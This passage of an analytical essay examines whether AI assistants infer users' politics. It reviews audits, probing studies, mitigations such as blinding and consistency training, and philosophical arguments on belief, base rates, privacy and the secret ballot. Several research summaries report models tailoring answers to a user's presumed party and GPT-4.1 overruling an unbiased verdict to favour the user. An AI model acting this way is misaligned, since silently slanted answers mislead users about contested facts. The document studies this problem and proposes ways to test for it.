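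Neither experiment measures the harm that political inference is most likely to cause. In both, the chatbot tried to move people towards a position, and in the eight-week study it argued against what they believed. An assistant that guesses a user's politics and leans the same way, without trying to persuade them, may leave their position unchanged but make them surer of it and less familiar with the other side's reasons. A survey that measures only changes in policy positions would not detect this.

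There is some evidence for that kind of harm. Fu and colleagues cite studies in which conversations with an AI made attitudes on contested issues more extreme and increased people's confidence in biased views. Soares and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who received a large, balanced set of facts on both sides of a controversy tended to become more moderate. An assistant that gives each user more of the facts that suit them may lose some of that benefit, even when every fact is true.

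Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) analysed millions of comments on Reddit's largest political forum before and after the release of ChatGPT. Liberals there became more liberal and conservatives more conservative, though hostility between them fell. The researchers attribute the change to comments written with ChatGPT, which tended to echo the posts they replied to. This is mirroring, but the politics of those posts were already visible, and it affects what people publish rather than what an assistant tells them in private.

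Slants towards each user's own party can also cancel out in totals and averages. If ChatGPT tilts answers about the tariffs by 0.08 points towards the Republicans for the electrician, and equally towards the Democrats for the sister in Columbus, the average answer in Ohio is as balanced as before, but the answers these two receive are 0.16 points further apart. An audit of the average answer would find no bias, and a study of election results might find no effect on who won.

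## Whether an assistant can avoid guessing

One objection to a rule against guessing is that no assistant could follow it. An assistant has to write its answer for someone, so it assumes a default user when the prompt has no information about the real one. If it were forbidden to guess how the Ohio electrician votes, it would then only be replacing a guess based on something the electrician said with one based on nothing, which the electrician would have no chance to correct.

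### Who the model thinks is asking

The best evidence for the objection comes from Törnberg and Schimmel, who in April 2026 collected 30,990 answers from six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used three standard tests of political leaning: the Political Compass Test, Pew's typology quiz, and 1,540 Pew survey questions that Democrats and Republicans had already answered. When the models had no information about the person asking, all six leaned left on all three tests.

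The researchers then took the 500 survey questions that most divide the parties and added a line such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." For the 30 most divisive questions, they also had the models say which answer the asker wanted to hear.

| Asker | Share of questions on which the model was closer to Democrats | How often the model said the asker wanted the Democratic-coded answer |
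|---|---|---|
| Not described | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

The conservative line cut the share of questions on which a model was closer to Democrats by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model, while the progressive line raised it by 10 to 17 points. On a finer measure of distance from each party's answers, the conservative line moved the models eight times as far as the progressive line did.

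Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the models were already adapting their answers to an assumed user when the prompt didn't describe one. When asked to describe the likely user, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of their descriptions, mostly because of the multiple-choice format. If the models were already giving left-leaning answers to suit such a person, telling them that the user was progressive would change those answers little. On this reading, tests of political bias partly measure how a model adapts its answers to suit the tester.

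The rival explanation is that the models themselves lean left, and so have little room to move further left. Suppose that on a scale of answers, a progressive prefers −5, a conservative prefers +5, and a model's own answer is −4. If the model moves halfway towards the preferred answer of any user who states their politics, it moves 4.5 points for the conservative and 0.5 for the progressive. It moves nine times as far for the conservative even though it doesn't assume a default asker.

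Törnberg and Schimmel reply that the models furthest to the left by default moved the most for the conservative user, whereas models with firm left-wing views should have moved little. But the example produces the same pattern, since a model starting at −2 would move only 3.5 points. A model can have a political lean and still adjust its answers to the user's politics.

Two of their smaller results suggest that the models' left lean is real. On a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the models placed the default asker at 3.9, close to the middle. When the asker was "an ordinary American", a student or a retiree, the answers hardly changed: the largest average shift was 0.035 on a distance measure that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.47 for the conservative. If the left-leaning answers had been tailored to an academic, they should have changed more for a retiree. The 75%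 figure could also mean that models predict people will want whichever answer the models rate as correct. Törnberg and Schimmel don't claim that the lean would disappear with a truly neutral prompt, and they doubt that anyone could write one.

The objection is therefore right that the model's answer to an undescribed user still rests on some presumption about who is asking. But a presumption that applies to everybody differs from a guess about the electrician, because it gives the electrician and the sister in Columbus the same answer, even if that answer is slanted. A rule against guessing still has a clear meaning, which is that a mention of Mass should not change what the model assumes about the user when it answers a question about tariffs.

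### Reading a user's profile inside the model

A model might also estimate a user's politics without stating the estimate. Researchers look for such estimates by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a fact about the user from the numbers the model computes while reading a conversation.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, studied Llama 2 Chat 13B, now a very old model. They had language models write thousands of conversations by imaginary users, and trained probes to recognise each user's age, gender, education and social class. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time, which the researchers took as evidence that Llama 2 had a "user model".

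*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) shows that the probes' accuracy is much weaker evidence of a user model than it seems. Garg trained a classifier on the words and letter sequences of the same conversations, without using a language model. It scored 98% for age, 92% for gender, 97% for education and 96% for class, about the same as the probes. The imaginary users had been written to sound like their groups, so their words were enough to identify them. Garg adds that the language model may still have a user model.

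Chen, Wu and colleagues have better evidence from a second experiment, in which they altered the model's internal numbers to make it treat the user as, for example, richer or poorer. The answers changed in the expected direction on at least 93% of the test questions. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model first offered direct and connecting flights, but after the researchers made it treat the user as lower class, it said there were no direct flights. The experiment shows that the model's answers can depend on how it represents the user, but not how much they do in ordinary use, because the researchers chose how strongly to alter the numbers.

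Later work covers more attributes and newer models. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) added race and gave the probes a "no information" option, so they didn't have to assign every user to a group. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) covers 13 attributes in three open models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) looks for the individual neurons involved in such inferences. In one example, a user mentions lifting heavy weights, and the model fills in "Male" on an imaginary Wikipedia page about them.

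In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) trained probes on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress and found a direction inside Llama 3.1 8B that separates Republican from Democratic text. Given one Republican and one Democratic tweet, the probe ranked them correctly about 94% of the time. Pushing the model along this direction changed some of its answers. Asked for the best places in America to move to, it suggested Austin and Portland when pushed left, and Oklahoma City and Omaha when pushed right. Its advice on which car to buy didn't take on a political slant.

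Tam describes this as the model encoding information about its users, but the tweets came from politicians, and the experiment changed the model's own writing. Any model that can write like a Republican presumably needs to encode similar information, even if it never estimates how a user votes.

### Knowing and using

A model can encode a fact about someone and barely use it. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) compared how Mistral 7B represents 169 American groups, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29, with how those groups had answered Pew surveys. In some parts of the model, groups with similar opinions had similar representations, with correlations of up to about 0.63. Robbani also had the model predict a group's answers, a task that called for using the group's identity. But replacing the whole identity in the prompt with another moved the predictions by less than 2% of their average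 error.

Mistral 7B is small, and the models in the audits of political sycophancy clearly did use information about the user. So a successful probe doesn't show that an answer was tailored, and researchers have to compare the answers themselves. A company also doesn't have to remove all information about a user's politics from a model to stop it from affecting the answers, and removing it all may not be possible. When Tam removed the partisan direction, the model described Bernie Sanders neutrally but still completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a step back for patient care".

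### Telling the model to ignore it

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model not to take the user's identity into account. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested such instructions on GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model. In 65 scenarios, the model made a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. The researchers varied the person's race and gender and compared each decision with the one the model made when the scenario mentioned neither.

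Telling the models to ignore race and gender, or to answer as if they didn't know them, reduced their average favouritism towards some groups but moved individual decisions further from the blind ones, made without that information. On a log-odds scale, GPT-4.1's answers differed from its blind answers by 3.9 on average with no instruction, 4.6 when told to ignore the information, and 9.2 when told to answer as if it didn't know it. Like people, the models were bad at working out how they would have answered without a piece of information.

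Telling a model not to favour the user can also make it overcorrect. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates over cleaning, and varied only which side the user was on. GPT-4.1 favoured the user on average, but became biased against the user when they told it not to be sycophantic. An assistant told to disregard the electrician's politics might likewise overcorrect and, supposing him to be a Republican, give him a more negative account of tariffs than it gives other users, though nobody has tested this.

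### Keeping the cue from the model

If a model can't disregard what it has read about a user, the alternative is to withhold that information. Switching off memory withholds what the user said in earlier conversations. This can make a large difference on some tasks. In *The Personalization Trap* (2025), adding a user profile to memory changed how well 11 of 15 models judged other people's emotions, nearly always for the worse. The effect on political answers in the Princeton audit was much smaller. Switching off memory also removes useful information, and it doesn't help if the electrician mentioned Mass earlier in the same conversation.

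A more selective approach is to remove demographic cues from the question. Christian and Mazor had a copy of each model judge the scenario without seeing the person's race or gender, then gave the original model that verdict. This brought the model's decisions closer to the blind ones than any instruction did, and they no longer significantly favoured any group.

The blind copy helped less in the disputes. GPT-4.1 accepted its copy's verdict 83% of the time when the verdict favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. Christian and Mazor call this knowing sycophancy, since the model had an unbiased answer and sometimes overruled it for the user's benefit. An assistant would be safer if it used the blind answer.

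Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, built a system that avoids guessing. It finds statements of identity in a question, deletes those whose removal would not change the information needed for an answer, and has the model answer what is left. An optional last step adapts the answer's tone to the user and discards the adapted version if its meaning has changed.

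Across 18 identities, including four religions, the system reduced differences in answer quality by 77% on average. An instruction not to use the user's identity had less consistent effects. It reduced the differences by 73% on a test of general knowledge and 11% on a test of common misconceptions, but increased them by 32% on a test of refusing harmful requests.

The identities were mostly explicit, as in "I am Christian", and the questions weren't about political opinion. The system would probably handle "I'm Catholic, have the tariffs helped?" It would struggle when small remarks over months of conversation together suggest the user's party, because the remarks are often part of what the user is asking about. For example, removing "Tesla" from a question about repairing one would remove information needed to answer it.

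### Training for consistent answers

Consistency training teaches a model to answer a question the same way with and without an irrelevant cue. Irpan and colleagues (2025) report in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* that two versions of this training made Gemini 2.5 Flash less susceptible to such cues. The model learns from its own answers to the question without the cue, so nobody has to write example answers to thousands of political questions.

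However, the training may also make models ignore cues they should use. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared four methods on two small models, using hints such as "I believe the answer is B". All four made the models less likely to follow wrong hints, but reduced the influence of correct hints about as much. The models had learned to give hints less weight without learning to distinguish correct ones from wrong ones. If the same happens with facts about users, a model trained to disregard "I live in Ohio" when discussing tariffs might also disregard it when asked how to register to vote.

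Training always put the hint before the question, and most of the methods worked much less well when the hint came after the answer options. A company that trained its assistant on profiles placed at the start of a conversation would need to check whether the training still works when the user mentions the parish at the end.

Results on sycophancy are also mixed. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that methods that reliably stopped models from cheating on tasks also consistently made them more sycophantic. A model that already agrees with everyone can become more consistent by agreeing more reliably.

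In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to politics by rewarding a model for treating paired topics, such as socialism and capitalism, alike. The model's score for even-handed framing rose from 21% to 62%, higher than any commercial model they tested, and the model also became more helpful. They varied the topic but not the person asking, though a company could presumably adapt the method to pairs of users.

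### Showing users the guess

Chen, Wu and colleagues built a dashboard that shows what the model appears to infer about the user and lets the user change it. They tried it with 19 people, most of them students or researchers. After six turns of conversation, the dashboard was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Over whole conversations, it was right more often about men than about women.

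Participants liked being able to see and correct the profile, and they used the controls to find differences they would otherwise have missed. One man asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary but got only eight days when he set his class to low. A woman got better answers after setting her gender to male, and said it made her sad that the better settings didn't match her.

Five participants were uncomfortable seeing the model's inferences about them, and a display reading "Republican, 64%" would probably bother more people than one reading "aged 25 to 34". To correct a political guess, the electrician would have to tell the assistant how they vote, which they may have chosen to keep private. A better control would let them turn off political tailoring without saying whether the guess was right.

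### Swapping only the cue

None of these remedies guarantees that a model makes no guess, and an outsider couldn't verify such a guarantee. But an outsider can check whether a cue changes the answer by asking the same question twice with one cue and twice with another, keeping everything else the same. The assistant passes if answers to different cues differ no more than repeated answers to the same cue. The repeats allow for random variation, as in the Princeton audit. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, similarly defines sycophancy as failing to give the same answer when only the user's apparent preferences change.

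The test also needs no neutral prompt, because it compares two cues with each other. Timoneda included conversations in which the user revealed nothing, to find each system's baseline, but Törnberg and Schimmel's results suggest that a model's answers may reflect assumptions about the user even then.

Suppose judges rate answers about tariffs from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), and the invented results are:

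| What the user mentioned earlier | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Getting back from Mass | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Getting back from the gym | 0.0 | −0.4 |

Repeated answers differ by 0.4 in each row. Pairing each Mass answer with each gym answer gives differences of 0.8, 1.2, 0.4 and 0.8, which average 0.8. That is twice the difference between repeats, so the assistant fails. If the gym answers had been +0.6 and +0.2, the average difference would have been 0.3, and the assistant would have passed.

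Four answers are too few to judge an assistant by, so a real test would average over many questions and several pairs of cues. It should also look at the direction of the differences, because a small, steady tilt is easy to miss from their size alone. If ratings follow a bell curve and repeats differ by 0.4 on average, a tilt of 0.2 towards the Republicans after every mention of Mass raises the average size of the difference between cues only from 0.40 to 0.43. With 100 questions, the signed differences would show the tilt clearly, averaging 0.2 with a margin of error of about 0.07.

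Ratings of slant can miss omissions, so testers should also count how often each group of answers includes particular facts, such as the effect on prices. They should publish how much the answers vary when the same question is repeated, since wide variation can hide a large effect. An assistant that gives everybody the same slanted answer will pass the test, so the test can't replace checking that shared answer for slant.

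The standard is too strict when a cue changes what is true for the user. If the electrician asks how to register to vote, swapping Ohio for Maine should change the answer, because the states have different rules. Age also matters if a user asks whether they can vote. Testers can handle these cases by keeping the relevant cue fixed and swapping the others. For example, a churchgoer and an atheist in the same Ohio town should get the same registration deadline.

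Testers should decide which cues are relevant before seeing the answers, and keep the exemption for them narrow. Otherwise a company could call religion relevant to any question about abortion and so excuse the tailoring that the test is meant to catch. A fair rule would exempt a cue only if it changes which facts apply to the user, not if it only suggests which facts the user would like to hear.

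The copper wire example falls in between. Testers could allow the extra sentence about copper, but remove it before comparing answers and require the rest to match what a nurse gets.

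## Whether an accurate guess can still wrong the user

Suppose a company made its assistant's guesses about politics perfectly calibrated, so that of the users given a 57% chance of voting Republican, 57% did, and the assistant never treated a slight lean as a strong one. Real guesses fall well short of this, since even good statistical models get an American's vote wrong about one time in three. But if the Ohio electrician would still have a complaint against the perfect guesser, better data would not resolve the complaint.

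Philosophers have debated whether an accurate guess about someone can still wrong them, mostly using examples about race. Some of their arguments apply to politics much better than others.

### Whether a belief can wrong someone

The historian John Hope Franklin gave a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington in 1995, the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Franklin, who was Black, replied that the attendants all wore uniforms and that one of them would help her. Years later he told the story as an example of how entrenched racist stereotypes remained, according to Duke University Libraries (2015). Gendler (2011) points out in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias* that the club had very few Black members and that nearly all its attendants were Black, so the base rates favoured the woman's guess.

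Basu describes a similar mistake at a conference dinner in *What We Epistemically Owe To Each Other*. Jim takes a fellow philosopher for a waiter because of their skin colour and asks where his water is. Even if Jim apologised for the request and explained that his evidence supported his belief, Basu thinks the other philosopher would still reasonably resent him, because the belief was part of the wrong.

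Basu and Schroeder (2018), in *Doxastic Wronging*, argue that one person can wrong another simply by holding a belief about them. In their main example, a recovering alcoholic, eight months sober, comes home from a reception where another guest spilled wine on their sleeve. The alcoholic's spouse smells the wine and concludes that they have been drinking again. The spouse could apologise for not asking first, or for the look that gave the belief away. Basu and Schroeder argue that neither apology would satisfy anyone if the spouse still believed it, which suggests that the belief itself hurts.

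Basu thinks a belief can wrong someone even if it is true and unflattering to nobody. That could include "probably a Republican", which isn't an accusation in the way that "drinking again" is. Basu's example is Sherlock Holmes, who works out where strangers come from and what they eat by studying their shoes and the stains on their clothes. People dislike this even when he is right about something trivial. Basu explains their annoyance with the philosopher P. F. Strawson's idea that we can either engage with people as participants in a relationship or study them as objects to predict and manage. An assistant that works out the electrician's party from a parish, a trade and a town does much the same thing as Holmes.

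But Holmes announces his conclusions, often rudely, and that may be what annoys people. Basu therefore adds cases in which nobody else ever learns of the belief. A security guard thinks a customer has stolen the purse she is carrying, but he dislikes his employer and does nothing. A racist hermit finds a photograph of a man called Sanjeev and concludes that he smells of curry, which happens to be true because Sanjeev has just cooked one. Basu thinks the guard and the hermit both wrong the person they are thinking about.

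These examples get much of their force from the racism and the suspicion of theft. If the hermit had instead found a parish newsletter and concluded that the electrician votes Republican, it would be much harder to say how the electrician had been wronged. Basu also accepts that predicting people can be a way of caring for them, and that people sometimes invite it. Someone who asks an assistant for personal advice has invited some prediction.

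Basu and Schroeder themselves raise the further difficulty that people don't normally wrong someone by doing what they have adequate justification for doing. A man who misses lunch with a friend because his father is dying owes the friend no apology. It is hard to see why someone whose belief meets every standard that knowledge requires should owe one either. Basu and Schroeder reply that the moral stakes partly determine how much evidence a belief needs. On their view, a fully justified guess about the electrician's politics wrongs nobody, but the assistant may need more evidence than a parish and a trade to justify it.

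### Whether 57% confidence is a belief

Philosophers call a degree of confidence a credence. Believing something, in the ordinary sense, means treating it as settled, and a credence of 57% is far from that. A company might therefore say that its assistant doesn't believe anything about how the electrician votes.

Enoch and Spectre, in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, doubt that this distinction matters so much. Suppose the spouse doesn't come to believe that the drinking has started again, but goes from 10% to 80% confident that it has. This would hurt the alcoholic in much the same way, as would the belief that the drinking had "probably" started again. Yet a rational person's confidence has to follow the evidence. If an 80% credence wrongs the alcoholic even when the evidence supports it, then morality requires the spouse to misjudge the evidence. Enoch and Spectre reject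 that implication and conclude that neither credences nor beliefs wrong people.

Quanbeck, in *Belief, Blame, and Inquiry*, replies that forming a belief closes an inquiry, while raising a credence (a degree of confidence) leaves it open, so a believer can wrong someone by closing the question too early. A belief can also amount to blaming someone, which a credence cannot.

Quanbeck's point about inquiry gives a practical way to judge an assistant. If the assistant keeps its estimate at 57% until the electrician mentions a union meeting, then revises it, the question is still open. If it writes "Republican" in a note and relies on that note from then on, it has closed the question, whatever its initial estimate. It also closes the question if it always acts on its best guess, as Claude nearly always did when predicting survey respondents' votes.

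### When the stakes raise the bar

Moral encroachment is the idea that moral stakes affect how much evidence a belief needs. Basu (2021), in *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, and Enoch and Spectre both stress that this is separate from the claim that beliefs can wrong people. A belief might need more evidence because of the stakes and still have enough. And if it doesn't have enough, that does not by itself mean the believer owes anyone an apology.

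In *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, Bolinger discusses someone who believes that a man called Jones is a janitor because most Salvadoreans at his school are janitors. Bolinger argues that this is a mistake in reasoning as well as bad manners. Given the harm an error could do, the believer isn't justified in taking the claim for granted, however probable it is. The errors also mostly affect the same people, because others keep making the same assumption about them.

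Weighing the gain from a right guess against the loss from a wrong one roughly illustrates this, though Bolinger's own account is about which possibilities a person may ignore. If the gain and the loss are equal, a guess is justified when it is more than 50% likely to be right, so a 57% chance that the electrician is a Republican is enough. If the loss is four times the gain, the threshold rises to 80%. The same 57% could therefore justify guessing which example the electrician will like, but not assuming what they think of abortion.

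A company can't escape this argument by pointing out that its assistant deals only in probabilities. The philosopher Sarah Moss argues that degrees of belief can amount to knowledge in the same way as full beliefs, so they can also fall short of it. Moss suggests that people often have a moral duty to keep in mind that the person before them may be an exception, and that while they do so, statistics alone can't give them knowledge about that person. (Moss has since published a paper called *How to Do Without Encroachment*.)

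Moral encroachment can also make a belief easier to justify. *Moral Encroachment and Positive Profiling* discusses racial generalisations for which high stakes seem to have this effect. A company might likewise claim that overlooking a user's politics does so much harm that weak evidence should be enough to infer them. It would then have to show that the harm is real, which looks difficult for a question about tariffs.

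### Evidence as the only standard

Other philosophers think bad guesses already fail ordinary standards of evidence, so moral stakes aren't needed to explain what is wrong with them. According to Enoch and Spectre, Georgi Gardiner agrees that a morally mistaken belief also involves a mistake about evidence, but holds that the evidential mistake comes first and explains the moral one. They credit Endre Begby with similar criticisms.

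Their own version of the argument breaks the reasoning at the Cosmos Club into steps. Applied to the electrician, it would go:

1. Most small-town voters are Republicans.
2. So a small-town voter picked arbitrarily is probably a Republican.
3. So this electrician is probably a Republican.
4. So this electrician is a Republican.

Step 1 is acceptable if the figures support it, and step 2 follows. Step 3 assumes that the electrician is a typical small-town voter, and a lack of contrary evidence doesn't establish that. One new fact could also overturn the assumption. If the electrician turned out to be a Latino man, the best guess might well be "Democrat". Step 4 drops the remaining doubt. The woman at the Cosmos Club also ignored the fact that Franklin wasn't wearing a uniform.

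This account explains well what is wrong with an overconfident guess, but it applies less to a perfect guesser, which would stop at step 3 with an estimate of 57% based on the evidence so far. Enoch and Spectre think that even step 3 is usually hard to justify, but that seems too strict. Doctors and insurers make such estimates all the time, and if evidence is the only standard, a forecaster who has used what is available and admits how little there is has made no obvious error.

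The electrician might still wish that nobody had guessed their politics. Enoch and Spectre compare this kind of wish to wanting other people to find one attractive. The wish can matter a great deal to someone, but nobody wrongs them by failing to fulfil it. Enoch and Spectre accept that people have moral duties related to belief, such as looking for more evidence, hearing someone out and taking care over how they act. Breaches of those duties could account for most of what is objectionable about political guessing.

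### The price of ignoring base rates

Gendler gives the main argument against refusing to use group statistics, beginning with an example from a CIA training text. A pilot who identifies enemy jets correctly 80% of the time reports that a Cambodian jet has attacked him. In that area, 85% of the jets are Vietnamese and 15% are Cambodian. Of every 100 jets, he will correctly identify 12 as Cambodian and mistake 17 Vietnamese jets for Cambodian ones, so the chance that his report is right is 12 in 29, or 41%. Most people guess well above 50% because they forget how rare Cambodian jets are.

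The same arithmetic applies to neighbourhoods. Suppose 85% of voters in a Columbus neighbourhood are Democrats, and writing style correctly indicates a person's party 80% of the time. A resident who "sounds Republican" is still more likely to be a Democrat, so an assistant that could consider writing style but not the neighbourhood would be wrong about most of the residents it labelled Republican. Banning only demographic cues could therefore make political guesses worse.

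People sometimes refuse to use accurate information about groups. Gendler describes experiments by Philip Tetlock and colleagues in which participants accepted that insurers could charge more in riskier neighbourhoods. After learning that risk was correlated with race, many of them, especially liberals, rejected the same figures. Gendler's "sad conclusion" is that a society structured by race seems to make it "impossible to be both rational and equitable". People can either ignore accurate information or use it and treat members of different groups differently.

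The dilemma is serious for an insurer, who has to set a premium, but less so for an assistant explaining tariffs. The assistant can give the same explanation whether the electrician has a 20% or an 80% chance of being a Republican, so it loses almost nothing by not estimating that chance. If the task depends on the user's politics, the assistant can ask.

Several replies to Gendler apply more easily to software than to people. *Implicit racial bias and epistemic pessimism* argues that people's stored associations don't always become active, and that people can arrange their surroundings to avoid triggering them. A developer can do this far more thoroughly, by deleting the mention of Mass before the model answers. It is barely coherent for a person to think "the evidence points to Republican, but I refuse on moral grounds to think so," but a company can avoid this problem by deciding in advance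 what information its product receives.

*Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk* answers the sad conclusion with what it calls good news. As Quanbeck summarises this approach, evidence sometimes permits more than one degree of confidence, and morality can then help to choose among them. For example, the odds that the electrician is a Republican range from about even to fairly high, depending on which groups the assistant puts them in. An assistant that settled on even odds out of caution would still be consistent with the evidence.

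None of this means a company should try to erase information about how groups vote from its model. *Stereotyping, Rationality, & the Cognitive Architecture of Virtue* argues that people who knew nothing about stereotypes couldn't recognise when someone was being wronged by one. A model without information about how Catholics vote also couldn't answer a student who asked.

### Treating people as individuals

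The most familiar complaint about judging people by group statistics is that it fails to treat them as individuals. *Differences That Make a Difference* gives the example of an ambitious young woman whom an employer passes over because women are more likely to leave a job to raise children. She has never considered leaving, and asks the employer not to judge her by her group.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen challenges this complaint by arguing that everything anyone knows about an individual is ultimately statistical. Liu and Liang (2020), who defend the ideal of respecting individuality, illustrate the problem with someone who calls another person "sweetie". This suggests the two are a couple only because people who talk like that usually are, even though it seems to be evidence about these two in particular. Similarly, "I voted Republican in 2024" is a fact about the electrician, but it helps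 predict their next vote only because people who have voted for a party once usually do so again.

Lippert-Rasmussen concludes that treating people as individuals means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, including statistics. On this view, an assistant would treat the electrician less as an individual if it ignored the parish or if it considered only the parish.

Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, also allows generalisations, but argues that respecting people as individuals means respecting that they shape their own lives. On this account, anyone judging a person should give reasonable weight to the available evidence of how that person has used their autonomy, and should not judge their choices in a way that belittles their ability to choose.

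The electrician may have chosen their trade and their church, so these deserve some weight, but what they have said about politics is much better evidence of how they have used their judgment. Some models weigh this evidence badly. In the experiments by Fu and colleagues, Kimi and GPT-OSS moved to the right when a user with a conservative profile argued for a left-leaning position, giving more weight to the user's group than to the user's own argument. The perfect guesser would revise its estimate in response to the argument, and so would meet Eidelson's first demand.

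But if treating the electrician as an individual requires more information about them, the assistant has a reason to read more of their messages, and the fairest guess may also be the most intrusive. Eidelson and Lippert-Rasmussen both limit the demand to reasonably available evidence, but an assistant with a year of conversations in memory has a great deal available.

### Politics is meant to answer to reasons

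People don't choose their race, but they can change their politics and often expect to defend them, so guessing at politics is in some ways less serious. Basu thinks people owe more care in their beliefs to members of oppressed groups, who depend more on others for respect. On this view, a white man mistaken for staff at a Beyoncé concert is wronged, but less than Franklin was. American Republicans and Democrats don't have a comparable history of oppression as party members, and mistaking an electrician for a Republican doesn't lower the electrician's social standing.

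People are supposed to hold political opinions for reasons, and a guess based on someone's parish ignores those reasons. Quanbeck quotes an example by James Fritz and Elizabeth Jackson of a man who thinks it next to impossible for anyone to escape social forces, and so assumes that each stranger is very likely to fit a stereotype. This is insulting because it suggests that people don't think for themselves. An assistant that assumes an electrician's views on trade follow from going to Mass comes close to suggesting the same thing, even if it gets the views right.

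Marušić and White (2018), in *How Can Beliefs Wrong?*, also start from the interest people take in how others think of them. In Basu's summary, they hold that relationships and shared reasoning require a default entitlement to believe one another. If the electrician says "I honestly haven't decided", the assistant should believe them and stop answering as though they were a Republican who won't admit it.

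An assistant that guesses a user's politics from their race no longer treats the two as separate. In 2024, 83% of Black voters chose Kamala Harris, so "Democrat" is among the most accurate demographic guesses. But making that guess about a Black user implies that their race determines their opinions. The 17% who voted differently have two reasons to object, because the guess is wrong and because it was based on their race. Some of the 83% might also object to being judged by their race.

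### The estimate, the note and the answer

A guess can do harm at several points. In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, Basu separates the belief from what leads to it and what follows from it. In one example, two police officers, Stella and Stanley, hear at a briefing that 92% of the Black residents in their area have open arrest warrants. Each later sees a Black resident and believes that this person has one. Stella stops the resident and runs a check. Stanley, who knows that the police have been using warrants to raise money for the city, does nothing.

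Stanley seems admirable and Stella does not, so conduct matters. Basu uses the hermit and the security guard to argue that conduct isn't all that matters. But those examples depend on someone holding the belief, and philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. Some think that something has beliefs if treating it as having them is the best way to predict its behaviour, which might include a chatbot. Others require consciousness, or an understanding of what words refer to.

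Even if a model does have beliefs, Basu's theory fits it poorly. Under that theory, a believer should relate to others as people and not as things, and a model may be unable to do this. Basu says in a footnote that if Holmes were incapable of relating to people as people, his obligations would be reduced. The same reasoning would reduce a model's obligations, but not those of the company that built it. Critics of Basu and Schroeder often object that people can't control their beliefs, but a company has plenty of control over what its product estimates and remembers.

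So it makes more sense to ask what the company has done to the electrician. If the model makes a guess while reading a message, and the guess affects nothing and disappears, it is hard to see how that wrongs the electrician. Storing the guess is more serious, even if nobody has used it yet, because later models can act on it and employees, hackers or governments might get hold of it. The electrician also can't contest the record without knowing it exists.

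An assistant most clearly wrongs the user when it acts on the guess without telling them, and this doesn't depend on any theory of belief. The electrician asked what the tariffs had done and got an account that the assistant had adjusted to suit a Republican. They can't allow for the adjustment because they don't know about it. Guessing their party correctly doesn't excuse this, and only makes the slant more likely to please them.

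### Privacy when the facts aren't secret

The assistant could invade the electrician's privacy by using the fact that they attend a particular church, even though their neighbours already know it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains how. It holds that privacy requires information to flow in ways that suit the setting. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on whom the information is about, who passes it on, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. For example, patients tell doctors about their illnesses in confidence, so a doctor who passes the same information to a patient's employer violates the patient's privacy.

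The electrician mentioned Mass while planning a Sunday, perhaps, and the assistant used it months later to answer a question about trade. The fact stayed with the same company, but it moved from one setting to another without the electrician's agreement. The assistant also produced a new piece of information, a probable party, which nobody had given it. (Whether the law protects such inferences is a separate question.)

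For Nissenbaum, a new flow of information may be acceptable if it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old practice did. Using a home town to find the right registration deadline easily meets this test, but using a parish to decide which effects of the tariffs to mention does not, because people ask about the tariffs to understand what happened.

Greater accuracy weakens objections based on error but strengthens the privacy objection, so a company that improves its guesses can't expect to satisfy all its critics. If the electrician was equally likely to belong to either party, an estimate of 57% removes a little over 1% of the uncertainty about their party, measured by entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. An estimate of 95% removes about 71%.

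### The secret ballot

For much of the nineteenth century, British voters announced their votes in public, and landlords and employers could punish tenants and workers who voted against their wishes. The Australian colonies of Victoria and South Australia introduced the modern secret ballot in 1856. Britain adopted it in 1872, and American states began to do so in 1888. Voters may still tell anyone how they voted, but they can't normally prove it, so a briber doesn't know whether the bribe worked.

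One argument against inferring a user's politics is based on the secret ballot. Democracies keep each person's vote secret so that nobody can reward or punish it. A sufficiently accurate guess would restore some of that power, so by this argument companies shouldn't make such guesses, especially accurate ones.

A guess about someone's party that is right 57% of the time poses little danger. An employer who used such guesses to punish 100 presumed Republicans would punish 43 people who weren't Republicans. If the guesses were right 95% of the time, the employer would misidentify only five people, and the secret ballot would protect the other 95 much less than it was meant to.

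The argument from the secret ballot has limits. The secret ballot protects a person's vote, not the opinion behind it, and people have always guessed at their neighbours' politics. Ohio's public voter records even show which party's primary a person has voted in. The secret ballot also guards against bribery and threats, and an assistant that explains tariffs is doing neither.

John Stuart Mill's argument against the secret ballot doesn't justify hidden guesses about a user's politics. Mill thought that a vote was a public trust, and that voters should normally have to cast it in the open, where others could criticise it. He wanted voters to answer for their choices, and the electrician can't answer for a choice that an assistant has silently attributed to them.

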